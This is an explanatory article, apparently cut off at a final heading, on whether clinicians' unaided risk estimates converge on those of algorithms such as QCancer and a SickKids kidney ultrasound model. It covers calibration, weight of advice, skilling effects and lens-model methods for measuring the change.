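# How repeated use of a risk algorithm changes clinicians' own judgement

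## What does it mean for a clinician to converge on an algorithm?

A risk predictor is an algorithm that turns a patient's findings into a probability of a disease or event. Doctors and nurses find risk predictors in online calculators, electronic health records and the software that displays scans. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model diagnostic when it estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic when it estimates the chance of a later event, such as death after surgery. With either kind, the clinician still decides what to do.

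A clinician who uses a risk algorithm for months may see hundreds of its risk estimates, each for a patient the clinician has also assessed. This experience may change how the clinician judges risk without the algorithm. Clinicians converge on an algorithm when their unaided estimates move closer to the algorithm's. An unaided estimate is the probability a clinician gives for a patient without seeing the algorithm's output for that patient. Convergence may or may not improve clinicians' estimates.

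### How findings become a probability

British general practitioners (GPs) can use the QCancer family of cancer calculators. To build the bowel cancer version, its developers fitted equations to the records of about 2.4 million patients, of whom 4,798 were diagnosed within two years, to find which recorded findings were associated with the disease and how strongly. Among men, anaemia multiplied the rate of diagnosis by 3.3, weight loss by 4.1 and loss of appetite by 2.2. A finding used this way in a judgement is called a cue, and its cue weight is how much it changes the estimate.

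QCancer puts the risk of bowel cancer at 1.5 in 100 for a 60-year-old man who does not drink and has anaemia, a recent change in bowel habit and a family history of gastrointestinal cancer. Loss of appetite roughly doubles his risk, to 3.1. If he also has rectal bleeding, it rises to 48.6. The weights multiply, so a cue that adds a percentage point or two for a patient at low risk can add dozens for one who already has several warning signs. People who add up symptoms in their heads can easily miss this.

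Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025), in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, built newer models of the same type from the records of 7.46 million adults in England, with separate equations for men and women. For each type of cancer, the equation gives the patient a score, which is a constant plus the weighted sum of the findings:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

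Here each x is a finding (for a symptom, 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not) and each b is its weight. The probability of a given cancer is its exp(score) divided by (1 + the sum of exp(score) over all cancer types), where the 1 represents no cancer. Adding these probabilities gives the chance of any cancer. An algorithm that reads images has no such short list of named weights, so its users have less to learn from it besides its outputs.

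### Nearer to the algorithm, nearer to the truth

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event happens. For example, if estimates are well calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the disease (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). A single patient can't confirm or refute an estimate of 10%, so checking it takes a group.

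Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to give higher risk estimates to patients who have the disease than to those who do not. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke that discriminated almost equally well. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206. A clinician could usefully learn to rank patients as the second model does, but adopting its risk estimates would lead to overtreatment.

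Van Calster and colleagues also divide calibration into levels of strictness, which apply to a doctor's estimates as well as a model's. The loosest level requires the average estimate to match the overall rate of disease. The second requires that estimates be neither too extreme nor too close to that rate. The third requires that, among patients given the same estimate, the proportion with the disease match that estimate. Van Calster and colleagues regard the strictest level, which requires a match for every possible combination of findings, as utopian.

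Suppose a doctor thinks 20 in 100 patients with certain findings have the disease, while the algorithm's estimate is 4 in 100. Follow-up of many such patients shows that 8 in 100 have it.

| Doctor's estimate (in 100) | Distance from the algorithm's 4 | Distance from the observed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

When an algorithm estimates a risk at 4% and the observed rate is 8%, a doctor who lowers an estimate from 20% to 10% moves closer to both figures. A doctor who goes from 8% to 4% also moves closer to the algorithm, but away from the observed rate. A study that recorded only the distance to the algorithm would count both changes as progress. The first doctor's estimate of 10% is already more accurate than the algorithm's. Lowering it to 8% would improve it further, but lowering it to 4% would make it less accurate than it is now.

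Algorithms can underestimate risk. When Hippisley-Cox and Coupland checked the older QCancer equations against recent English records, the equations tended to give probabilities that were too low for most cancers, though not for testicular and ovarian cancer. Observed rates can also be too low. The new models appeared to overpredict in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their developers explain that this was probably because the data from those nations lacked the linked hospital and registry records that would have revealed more of the cancers.

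The literature does not always distinguish convergence on an algorithm from better calibration. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) tested GPs on vignettes (written descriptions of hypothetical patients) and reported that the GPs' estimates became "better calibrated over time", meaning closer to QCancer's. The experiment could detect convergence, but because hypothetical patients have no outcomes, it could show better calibration only to the extent that QCancer was right about patients of that kind.

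### Following the algorithm today, judging differently tomorrow

Reliance is how far a clinician follows the algorithm's output for the current patient. Researchers usually measure it by asking for an estimate, showing the output and asking again. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) did this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who estimated the chance of a urinary infection in six vignettes. Some physicians received a positive or negative result described as an AI prediction, and others received the same result described as a urine dipstick test with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result was described as an AI prediction, and about one-third of them effectively ignored the AI.

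More reliance is not always better, and the design of the Danish experiment lets us calculate how much the AI result should have changed physicians' estimates. The result had a sensitivity of 80% (it was positive in 80 of 100 infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (it was negative in 60 of 100 uninfected ones). By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, a physician who starts at 50 in 100 should rise to 67 after a positive result and fall to 25 after a negative one. Physicians moved about as far as they should after a positive result and too little after a negative one. These findings concern reliance on the AI result; the experiment did not test whether physicians would judge the next patient differently without one.

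A doctor may accept an algorithm's every output without changing their own judgement, and revert to old habits once the software is down. In the GP experiment, GPs moved their estimates about 10 percentage points towards QCancer after seeing its figure for the patient, but the gap between their unaided estimates and QCancer narrowed by only 1.6 points from the first session to the second.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give this separation a formal shape. Their "immediate" effect is what happens to patients' outcomes when a clinician receives the algorithm's help for the first time. Their "habituation" effect is the difference between help on the latest of many occasions and help for the first time. The two add up to the total effect of deploying the algorithm. Neither describes the clinician without it,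 and for that they define a "skilling" effect at time t:

skilling effect = average outcome (help before t, none at t) − average outcome (no help at any time)

If higher scores mean better outcomes, a negative value indicates deskilling, meaning that clinicians perform worse unaided after exposure than they would have without it. A positive value indicates upskilling. The comparison is with clinicians who never had the algorithm, rather than with the same clinicians at an earlier date, because skills also change for other reasons. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt in any way with how users' behaviour changes over repeated exposure.

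Convergence and the skilling effect are different measures. The doctor whose estimate drifts from 8 to 4 in 100 has converged, but if the guideline calls for referral at 3 in 100, both estimates lead to referral, so the patients' care stays the same and the skilling effect for them is zero.

### What repeated exposure can teach

A clinician who repeatedly sees an algorithm's output could gain a better sense of the general level of risk, weigh cues differently, get better at guessing the output, or develop a habit of waiting for it. These changes can occur together, and each of the first three would bring the clinician's judgements closer to the algorithm's.

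The general level of an algorithm's estimates is the easiest thing for a clinician to learn. GPs in the vignette experiment overestimated risk, relative to QCancer, in 70% of their answers, and a doctor who overestimates can close much of the gap by lowering every estimate. Suppose a doctor gives a risk of 30 in 100 to a patient with weight loss and 15 in 100 to a patient with anaemia, where the algorithm gives 6 and 9. Halving both estimates cuts the average gap from 15 percentage points to about 5. The doctor still ranks the two patients in the opposite order to the algorithm, and has learned nothing about weight loss or anaemia.

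Learning cue weights means changing how much each finding counts. The doctor in this example would come to take anaemia more seriously relative to weight loss. Kostopoulou and colleagues hope for this kind of learning when they suggest that calculators could help GPs "internalise the weighting of risk factors". It is the more valuable lesson because doctors can apply it to new combinations of findings.

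Predicting an algorithm's output is another, separate skill. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital who reads kidney ultrasounds of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that can signal a blockage. Rickard also oversaw an AI model that predicts how severe a case is, and over time she found she could anticipate how it would classify a scan. The model was then in a silent trial, meaning it ran on real patients but its output was kept out of their care. Jethro Kwong, Rickard and their colleagues named the effect induced belief revision, meaning a change in a clinician's judgement caused by exposure to a model or its data, even when the model is not in use.

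A clinician who learns to predict a model's outputs learns about patients only to the extent that the model is accurate. *The silent trial* reports on a model for obstructed kidneys in infants whose discrimination, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it was first run on new patients. The developers traced the fall to causes such as a change in image format and brought the figure back to between 0.85 and 0.91. A clinician who had learned to predict the model's outputs before the fix would have learned to predict outputs that were no better than chance.

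A clinician who gets into the habit of waiting for the algorithm's output may not form an estimate at all. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians planning treatment with AI information, distinguishes "confirmation", where the clinician already had a plan and the AI agreed, from "acceptance", where the clinician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Acceptance was less common, but it is the case in which clinicians don't exercise their own judgement. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that each such delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but that together they erode the skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a physicist in radiation oncology describes an accompanying loss of confidence: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." That is one person's account, and it concerns treatment plans rather than probabilities. The usual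 experiments are poorly suited to detecting this habit because they require every participant to give an estimate before seeing the output.

### A style of reasoning, in measurable terms

People sometimes worry that clinicians will come to "think like the algorithm". This can be measured if it means that they come to rely on similar findings, give each one a similar weight, and act at a similar probability. A researcher can estimate which findings a clinician uses and how much weight each one gets by collecting the clinician's risk estimates for many vignettes in which the findings vary, then fitting an equation to those estimates, much as QCancer's developers fitted one to diagnoses. This is more informative than an interview because clinicians are often poor at describing how they weigh findings.

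A doctor's estimate of risk is separate from the threshold at which they refer. Two doctors may both put a patient's risk at 4 in 100, and one refers while the other waits. QCancer contains no threshold. In Britain it comes from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. In May 2025 NICE extended its advice on suspected cancer referral to people whose symptoms indicate a 3% or higher probability of stomach or oesophageal cancer. Under that rule, the drift from 8 to 4 in the worked case doesn't change the referral decision, but a threshold of 5% would cancel the referral. An algorithm that shows only an alert has a threshold built in, and its users may also absorb that threshold without seeing it as a choice.

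The step from findings to diagnosis is inductive, though clinical writing often calls it deductive. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion: if every patient with a risk of 3 in 100 or above should have a referral, and this patient's risk is 4 in 100, then this patient should have one. Anaemia and weight loss don't guarantee cancer in this way. Past patients with those findings had cancer at a certain rate, and the clinician and the algorithm both use that rate to estimate the next patient's risk. If two people deduce conflicting conclusions from the same premises, one of them has made a mistake in logic, but a doctor can estimate 8 in 100 and an algorithm 4 in 100 from the same findings without either having reasoned badly. Only the outcomes of many similar patients can show which estimate was closer.

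### Pupil and inspector

Clinicians are expected both to learn from the algorithm and to check it. Kostopoulou and colleagues propose cancer calculators as training material for new GPs, and they told participants that the algorithm should support referral decisions without determining them. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric nephrology*, a review, makes clinicians responsible for judging whether an AI output is plausible and fits the individual patient's course. If a doctor's own estimate is 8 and the algorithm's is 4, the difference can prompt the doctor to ask what the algorithm has missed, but a doctor who has converged on 4 loses that reason to check.

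An example from surgery suggests that a clinician's separate opinion can improve an algorithm's predictions. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a British calculator, predicts death within 30 days of an operation from six facts about the patient and the procedure. Bedford and colleagues report that discrimination rose from 0.90 to 0.92 when a 2020 update added the clinician's own estimate of the risk. The gain is small, and the margins of error overlap. Any gain would have to come from information in the clinicians' estimates that the six facts did not capture, so clinicians who had learned to reproduce the calculator would have had nothing to add.

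## Do clinicians' own estimates move towards the algorithm's with repeated use?

Two studies suggest that they do. In the GP experiment with QCancer, the GPs' estimates moved slightly over two short sessions. In a case study of Mandy Rickard, the SickKids nurse practitioner, her practice changed a great deal over three years, but a study of one clinician can't rule out many other causes.

### The GP experiment

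Kostopoulou and colleagues invited 400 GPs who had joined their earlier studies, and 157, including seven trainees, took part between June and September 2020. Only 28 participants ever used a cancer risk calculator at work, so for most the experiment was probably their first regular exposure to one.

Each vignette first listed facts about the patient, such as age, body mass index and smoking, and then described the symptoms that had brought the patient in. The researchers included only findings that QCancer uses, and combined them so that the risk of bowel cancer ranged from 0.6% to 57%, with a median of about 4%.

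For each patient, the GP first estimated how many of 100 patients with the same risk factors and symptoms were likely to have bowel cancer, and gave a range they were almost certain contained the right figure. They also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to make an urgent referral. The GP then saw the vignette again with the algorithm's figure and their own answers, which they could revise. GPs had to retype any answer they wanted to keep, so that they wouldn't keep it out of laziness. The researchers never named the algorithm, but half of the GPs read a short description of how its developers had built and tested it.

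The GPs began with three practice vignettes, with risks of 1%, 6% and 40%, and saw the algorithm's figure after each. They then worked through ten vignettes in random order. Twenty-four hours after finishing, they received a link to ten more. The two sets had almost identical ranges and averages of risk, and half the GPs began with each set, because an easier set on the second day could have been mistaken for learning.

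GPs first estimated each patient's risk without seeing the algorithm's figure for that patient, but after seeing its figures for all the earlier ones, so convergence would show up in these first estimates. They were on average 17.3 percentage points away from QCancer's in the first session and 15.7 points away in the second. Kostopoulou and colleagues estimated the fall at 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) of 0.7 to 2.5. They ignored the direction of each gap, because otherwise a GP who was 10 points above QCancer for one patient and 10 below for the next would have seemed to agree with it perfectly.

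They also analysed the results by position in the sequence, from the first vignette to the twentieth, and found that estimates moved 0.14 points closer to QCancer with each vignette. That makes 1.4 points over ten vignettes, so the two analyses describe the same movement. Most of the improvement appeared in the second session, though, so the movement was not steady. At 0.14 points per vignette, a GP would need more than 120 patients to close the gap, but the data give little reason to expect that rate to continue.

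### How the researchers explain the movement

Kostopoulou and colleagues had not expected this result. They explain it as covariation learning, in which people learn from repeated examples which features go together. A GP who sees a high figure whenever a patient has both rectal bleeding and weight loss, and a low one whenever a patient has abdominal pain alone, may come to expect those figures. Several GPs wrote comments suggesting they knew they had learned something, either in general or about how particular symptoms contribute to the risk of bowel cancer. The comments support this explanation, but a GP who had simply lowered every estimate would also have moved closer to the algorithm and might also have felt they had learned something.

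The researchers suggest that the improvement came on the second day because of consolidation, in which a new memory becomes stable while a person is away from the task. They also suggest that future studies vary the interval between training sessions and test whether booster sessions help.

If the explanation is right, risk calculators could fill a gap in medical training. GPs do not usually state the risk of cancer as a number, and they get no systematic feedback on such estimates. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, add that GPs see too few patients with possible cancer to judge from experience how accurate a calculator is. A GP who used QCancer every week would therefore get far more feedback from the algorithm than from patients' eventual diagnoses, so the calculator would strongly influence the GP's own estimates whether or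 not its figures were right.

### How the drift compares with reliance

The table sets this drift beside the GPs' reliance on the algorithm's figure for the patient in hand.

| | Average gap before (points) | Average gap after (points) | Movement towards QCancer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided estimates, first session to second | 17.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Same patient, before and after seeing QCancer's figure | 16.5 | 6.4 | about 10 |

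The second movement was about six times as large as the first and took seconds, whereas the first took ten or more patients and a day's wait.

Researchers who study advice express the second kind of movement as a weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it in full. If a GP estimates a risk of 20 in 100, sees that the algorithm's figure is 4 and changes the estimate to 11, the GP has moved 9 of the 16 points towards it, a weight of 0.56. Pálfi and colleagues found an average weight of 0.54 among the same 157 GPs.

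The same calculation for learning gives a much lower weight of about 0.09 (a move of 1.6 points across a gap of 17.3). If the GP in this example closed the gap by the same proportion, they would start at about 18.5 in 100 instead of 20 for a similar patient in the second session. Both estimates are far above the 3% referral threshold, so the GP would have no reason to decide differently.

Although the average weight was 0.54, only 12% of answers fell near the middle between the GP's first estimate and the algorithm's. GPs left their estimate unchanged in 29% of answers and adopted the algorithm's figure exactly in 27%. Those who gave narrow ranges around their first estimates, and so were presumably more certain of them, moved less. Reading the description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm made no detectable difference to how far GPs moved their estimates, although those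 who had read it liked the algorithm more at the end.

The GPs gave advice a lot of weight compared with other people in such experiments. Pálfi and colleagues review several earlier studies. In one, volunteers estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain, then saw other people's estimates, and mostly gave them weights between 0.2 and 0.3. In later studies, people gave computed advice weights of roughly 0.25 to 0.45, and a group of national security professionals gave it 0.15 to 0.30. People seem to follow good advisers more than poor ones. In one general knowledge experiment, participants gave advice a weight of 0.52 when the adviser was usually right and 0.26 when the adviser was usually wrong, even though they had to judge the adviser's quality from the answers.

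Pálfi and colleagues still think that a weight of 0.54 is too low. Averaging is best when two people of similar ability disagree, but QCancer's developers fitted it to the records of millions of patients, so the best weight for its figures is probably close to 1. This argument is strong for the vignettes, which contained only information that QCancer uses. It is weaker in a consulting room, where the GP may know that the patient's father died of bowel cancer at 45 or that the patient rarely complains.

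The experiment may also understate how much GPs would rely on the algorithm at work. Participants had to give their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, and people tend to stay near a number they have already given. In practice, GPs can open the calculator first, and Pálfi and colleagues expect that this would bring their final estimates closer to its figure.

Pathologists respond to AI advice in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The AI estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence was somewhat greater under time pressure. The experts also showed automation bias, giving up a correct answer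 for an incorrect one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment measures how far an AI estimate shifts experts' judgement of the image in front of them. It cannot show whether the experts' unaided judgement had changed, because the researchers did not bring them back a third time to work without the AI. Most studies of advice also leave out this step. In the GP experiment, unusually, the same people repeatedly gave unaided estimates and saw the algorithm's figure after each one.

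### Could something other than learning explain the drift?

The finding's greatest weakness is that the study had no control group. Every GP saw QCancer's figures for the 20 patients they judged over two days, so Kostopoulou and colleagues could not tell how much the GPs' estimates would have changed through practice alone.

Practice can narrow the gap between a doctor's estimates and the algorithm's even if the doctor learns nothing from the algorithm. Suppose a doctor who is not used to putting numbers on risk meets two similar patients, and QCancer's figure for each is 10 in 100. On the first day the doctor says 5 for one and 35 for the other, so the gaps are 5 and 25 points, an average of 15. On the second day the doctor meets two more such patients and says 20 for both, so the average gap is 10 points. The doctor's average estimate is 20 on both days, so the doctor has only become more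 consistent. A much smaller gain in consistency would be enough to produce a fall of 1.6 points. The three practice vignettes gave GPs some chance to get used to the task, but they may not have been enough.

GPs also knew that the algorithm's figure would appear next to theirs. Pálfi and colleagues suggest that some may have felt anxious about the comparison, which could have made them more willing to accept the algorithm's figure. This anxiety could also affect first estimates. A GP who had seen the algorithm give a lower figure ten times in a row might enter a lower number for the eleventh patient to avoid another correction, while still believing that the risk was higher. The question asked for the GP's own clinical judgement, but the design could not show whether a GP who gave a different answer had changed their belief.

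The design rules out several other explanations for the fall. A difference between the two sets of patients cannot explain it, because half the GPs saw them in the opposite order. Nor can less accurate GPs leaving after the first day, because the same 157 GPs answered all 20 vignettes. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a difference this large would rarely arise if estimates had not changed. Some caution is still needed, because Kostopoulou and colleagues chose the size of the experiment to study referral decisions and explored learning as an additional question. Their statistical model also allowed some GPs to start further from QCancer than others but did not allow GPs to learn at different speeds. A model that did would probably give a wider confidence interval.

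The figure of 1.6 points might also be too low. Before the researchers recorded anything, GPs saw QCancer's figures for the three practice patients, who had a low, a medium and a high risk. GPs could have learned the range of the algorithm's output from these patients, and the measured fall leaves out anything they learned before the first session began.

Little is known about how long the change lasts. The GPs gave their last estimates at the end of the second session, and they were still receiving the algorithm's figures until then. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not test them again a month later, and an effect that lasts overnight may not last through months of ordinary practice. Learning is also easier when similar cases come together, as they did in this study. All 20 vignettes described possible bowel cancer, and the researchers acknowledge that GPs would rarely see such patients one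 after another.

QCancer's figures are also an imperfect standard for judging improvement, since hypothetical patients have no outcomes, but the results allow a rough check on whether GPs were moving in a sensible direction. In the answers where GPs became less inclined to refer after seeing the algorithm's figure, their estimates fell from an average of 22.6% to 7.6%, against 3.5% for QCancer. Even if the true rate in such patients were twice QCancer's figure, at 7%, the GPs' first estimates would have been about three times too high and their revised estimates about right. For GPs who were already close to QCancer, it is much harder to tell whether the true rate was above or below their estimates.

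### A second experiment with GPs

The 2022 experiment was the first in a planned series, and the researchers said they were already studying how different ways of introducing an algorithm affect learning. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) returned to bowel cancer in *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, with 200 GPs who had not taken part in the earlier experiment. The GPs judged nine slightly adapted vignettes in one session, after three for practice. This time they first said whether they would refer the patient, then described the risk in words, as negligible, low, medium or high.

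GPs again changed their answers after seeing the algorithm's figure. They changed their judgement of risk in 35% of answers, lowering it more than twice as often as they raised it, and their inclination to refer in 25%. If "uncertain" counts as disagreement, their referral decisions agreed with the 3% threshold in 69% of answers before they saw the figure and 75% after. The main aim of the experiment was to find out what else influences referral. GPs who saw greater benefit to patients in referral were more likely to refer, and the researchers found no evidence that the algorithm weakened this link.

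The 2025 article does not examine whether GPs learn from the algorithm. It compares their answers before and after they saw the algorithm's figure for each patient, but does not compare early patients with late ones. The experiment was poorly suited to finding a small drift. It had no overnight break, when most of the earlier change seemed to happen, and a GP whose estimate fell from 20 to 18.5 in 100 would almost certainly use the same word for both. The article therefore neither replicates nor contradicts the learning effect found in 2022. Because the GPs saw the patients in random order and the data are public, someone could check whether the GPs' first judgements moved closer to QCancer's over the nine vignettes.

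### The nurse who could anticipate the model

The SickKids case involves a much longer exposure. Rickard leads a clinic for babies and children with hydronephrosis and sees up to 100 patients a month. Rickard checks each ultrasound for how swollen the kidney is and for other signs of an obstruction that may need surgery. Some children then have a nuclear scan, which is more invasive. Lauren Erdman, then a PhD student at the hospital, built the AI model that Rickard oversaw during its silent trial.

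Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom Rickard sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. SickKids says her reading of ultrasounds improved as a direct result of repeated exposure to the model, and that she made no other changes to her practice. The research team published the work in *NEJM AI* as *When the Model Trains You*, which Medical Xpress (2024) calls a case study.

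GPs in the vignette experiment could use QCancer's risk estimate for each patient, and mostly did. The SickKids trial was silent, so clinicians should not have relied on the model at all. If the team's interpretation is right, Rickard's decisions changed anyway, and the trial could no longer compare the model with a clinician uninfluenced by it.

The team distinguishes two forms of induced belief revision. Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the data that developers use to build a model, so it can happen before the model exists. For example, someone who sorts hundreds of ultrasounds and records which kidneys had an obstruction may develop an intuition for the difference without noticing. Model-induced belief revision comes from seeing the model's inputs and outputs many times, until the clinician can anticipate its prediction for a new image.

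The two forms teach clinicians different things. When labels record what happened to each child, labelling teaches the clinician about patients, much as ordinary experience does. The clinician and the model may come to agree because they have learned from the same children. Watching the model's outputs also teaches the clinician what mistakes the model makes. Neither a test of whether Rickard agreed with the model nor the fall from 80% to 58% can distinguish these two kinds of learning, although a test against children's outcomes might.

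### What a single clinic cannot show

Even if each percentage came from only 100 children, chance would produce a fall this large less than once in a thousand times. Other changes over the three years are harder to rule out. Rickard was reading ultrasounds almost daily and may have needed fewer nuclear scans as experience grew. The mix of patients could also have changed, for instance if other doctors had begun to send milder cases to the clinic. The hospital's general attitude to scanning or parents' preferences could have changed too. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the model.

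The case covers only one clinician, so it has no comparison group. Colleagues in the same clinic who had not seen the model would have been a useful one, because they would have faced the same patients and hospital habits. A single case also cannot show how common the effect is. Rickard was unusually close to the model, having overseen it and belonged to the team that studied it, whereas a doctor who consults a calculator twice a month has much less exposure.

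The rate of scanning is also an indirect measure of judgement. Rickard may have started to think obstructions were less likely, or may have raised the threshold for ordering a scan. Exposure to a model could raise that threshold by making a clinician more confident. Estimates that Rickard wrote down for each child before seeing the model's prediction would show which of these had happened.

Whether the children were better off depends on whether any of those who did not have the scan had an obstruction. If none did, Rickard spared 22 children in every 100 an unnecessary test. If some did, the fall in scans includes delayed diagnoses. SickKids regards the change as beneficial, and the model's later performance makes that plausible. *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis*, from Cincinnati Children's, reports results from December 2024 for the Hydronephrosis Severity Index, a model that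 Erdman began at SickKids. Its sensitivity was at least 90% and its specificity above 70%. At 90% sensitivity, a clinician who always agreed with the model would still miss one obstructed kidney in ten, so these figures do not show what happened to the children in Rickard's clinic.

The team calls induced belief revision a bias, even though it considers the effect helpful in this case. It recommends limiting how far a model can influence its users, especially where one person provides most of the critical care, so that clinical judgement remains distinct from the model's predictions. But if scans fell because clinicians' judgement improved, limiting the model's influence would also keep other clinicians from improving in the same way.

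The model has since finished its silent trial. According to a listing on Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial registrations, the next trial will test how the model's predictions affect clinicians' decisions and care plans for children up to two years old. A separate clinician, who will not know whether the first one changed the plan after seeing the prediction, will make the final decision about care. This protects the children while the researchers measure how much clinicians rely on the model. To find out whether Rickard's experience is typical, researchers would also need to compare the same clinicians' unaided readings before and after months of using the model.

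## Do clinicians take over the algorithm's way of weighing evidence, or only its numbers?

There is very little direct evidence that using an algorithm changes how clinicians weigh findings. In the GP experiment and the SickKids case, researchers recorded what clinicians concluded but not how much weight they gave each finding. The closest evidence comes from teaching experiments, most of them more than 30 years old, in which doctors and students received correct probabilities or correct weights. These experiments suggest that people can learn to rank patients better from a long series of probabilities, at least when the problem is simple. They also suggest that doctors can correct their estimates without changing how they treat patients.

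### How researchers recover a clinician's weights

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people judge things from cues that are only partly reliable. The Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis* (2002), a report on a meeting in Leeds, describes one of his studies. A researcher followed a student around campus, stopped her at various times to ask how large and how far away an object was, and then measured both.

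Brunswik's approach became the lens model, in which findings stand between the clinician and the patient's true state like a lens. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines ecological validity as how closely a finding tracks the patient's true state, cue utilisation as how closely it tracks the clinician's judgement, and achievement as how closely the judgement tracks the true state. In an example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and estimated how long each would live. The researcher compared their estimates with how many months each patient survived.

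Suppose a doctor reads four descriptions of patients with abdominal pain. One patient has no other findings, one also has anaemia, one has lost weight, and one has both anaemia and weight loss. The doctor puts their risks of cancer at 15, 17, 30 and 32 in 100. Anaemia adds 2 points whether or not the patient has lost weight, and weight loss adds 15 whether or not the patient has anaemia. All four answers fit one equation:

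estimate = 15 + 2 × anaemia + 15 × weight loss

Each finding is 1 or 0, as in the cancer equations, and the 15 at the start is the doctor's general level. Real answers are less tidy, so researchers collect many and use regression, a statistical method, to find the general level and weights that fit them best. Because QCancer's weights multiply instead of adding as they do in this example, researchers can first take the logarithm of each estimate, which turns multiplication into addition.

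In real patients, findings often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a doctor is responding to. Researchers get clearer answers if they choose the combinations themselves. Nurek, Hay and Kostopoulou (2023), in *Comparing GPs’ antibiotic prescribing decisions to a clinical prediction rule*, did this with STARWAVe, a rule that uses seven factors, such as wheeze and vomiting, to guide antibiotic prescribing for children with cough. They varied the factors systematically across 64 vignettes, and each of 188 GPs judged 32 of the vignettes without the rule.

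The method has limits. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, cautions that a regression equation may predict a physician's answers without describing what the physician was thinking. Doctors may also treat written cases differently from real patients. The rheumatologist John Kirwan found that colleagues judged patients and written versions of them very consistently, but according to the Brunswik Society report, researchers must check this again for every new set of cases.

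### Three ways to end up closer to the algorithm

Suppose the algorithm starts at 2 in 100 for patients with abdominal pain and adds 12 for anaemia and 8 for weight loss. The table compares its estimates with the doctor's original ones and with those the doctor would give after each of two kinds of change.

| Patient with abdominal pain and… | Algorithm | Doctor at first | Doctor after taking 10 off every estimate | Doctor after adopting the algorithm's weights |
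|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 2 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| anaemia | 14 | 17 | 7 | 27 |
| weight loss | 10 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| anaemia and weight loss | 22 | 32 | 22 | 35 |
| Average gap from the algorithm | | 11.5 | 5 | 13 |

If the doctor takes 10 points off every estimate, the average gap shrinks by more than half, but the doctor has learned nothing about anaemia or weight loss and still thinks the patient with weight loss is at higher risk than the patient with anaemia. If the doctor adopts the algorithm's weights instead, the four patients are in the algorithm's order, but the average gap grows because the doctor's estimates are still 13 points too high overall. A study that recorded only the average gap would therefore count a doctor who just lowered every estimate as the better learner.

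Researchers could distinguish the two changes by refitting the regression after months of exposure. If clinicians' risk estimates had fallen overall, the intercept would be lower. If clinicians had changed how they weighed the findings, the coefficients for those findings would change.

A doctor may also learn to predict the algorithm's output without believing it. Regression alone can't detect this, because a doctor who enters the expected output produces the same equation as one who has changed their mind. Researchers could ask two questions about each patient, "What do you think the risk is?" and "What risk will the algorithm give?", and fit an equation to each set of answers. If the second set had come to resemble the algorithm's output but the first had not, the doctor would have learned to predict the algorithm while keeping their own judgement. Mandy Rickard, the SickKids nurse practitioner,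 could anticipate the kidney model's classifications, but that alone doesn't show whether she judged the scans the same way.

Doctors can also come to agree with an algorithm by becoming more consistent. The lens model has an equation for this, and *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* describes its terms:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

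Re is how well the findings predict the outcome. Rs is how well they predict the clinician's estimates, which depends on how consistently the clinician applies the same weights. G is how closely the clinician's equation matches the equation for the outcome. C is any agreement between the estimates and the outcome that the two equations leave out, for example because the clinician noticed something that isn't on the list of findings.

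The equation becomes simpler if researchers compare the clinician with an algorithm instead of with outcomes. The findings completely determine the algorithm's output, so Re is 1, the second half of the equation is zero, and agreement is G × Rs. If a doctor has a G of 0.8 and an Rs of 0.7, the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the algorithm's is 0.56. If practice raises Rs to 0.8, the correlation rises to 0.64, even though the doctor's weights have not changed.

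### The GPs may only have lowered their estimates

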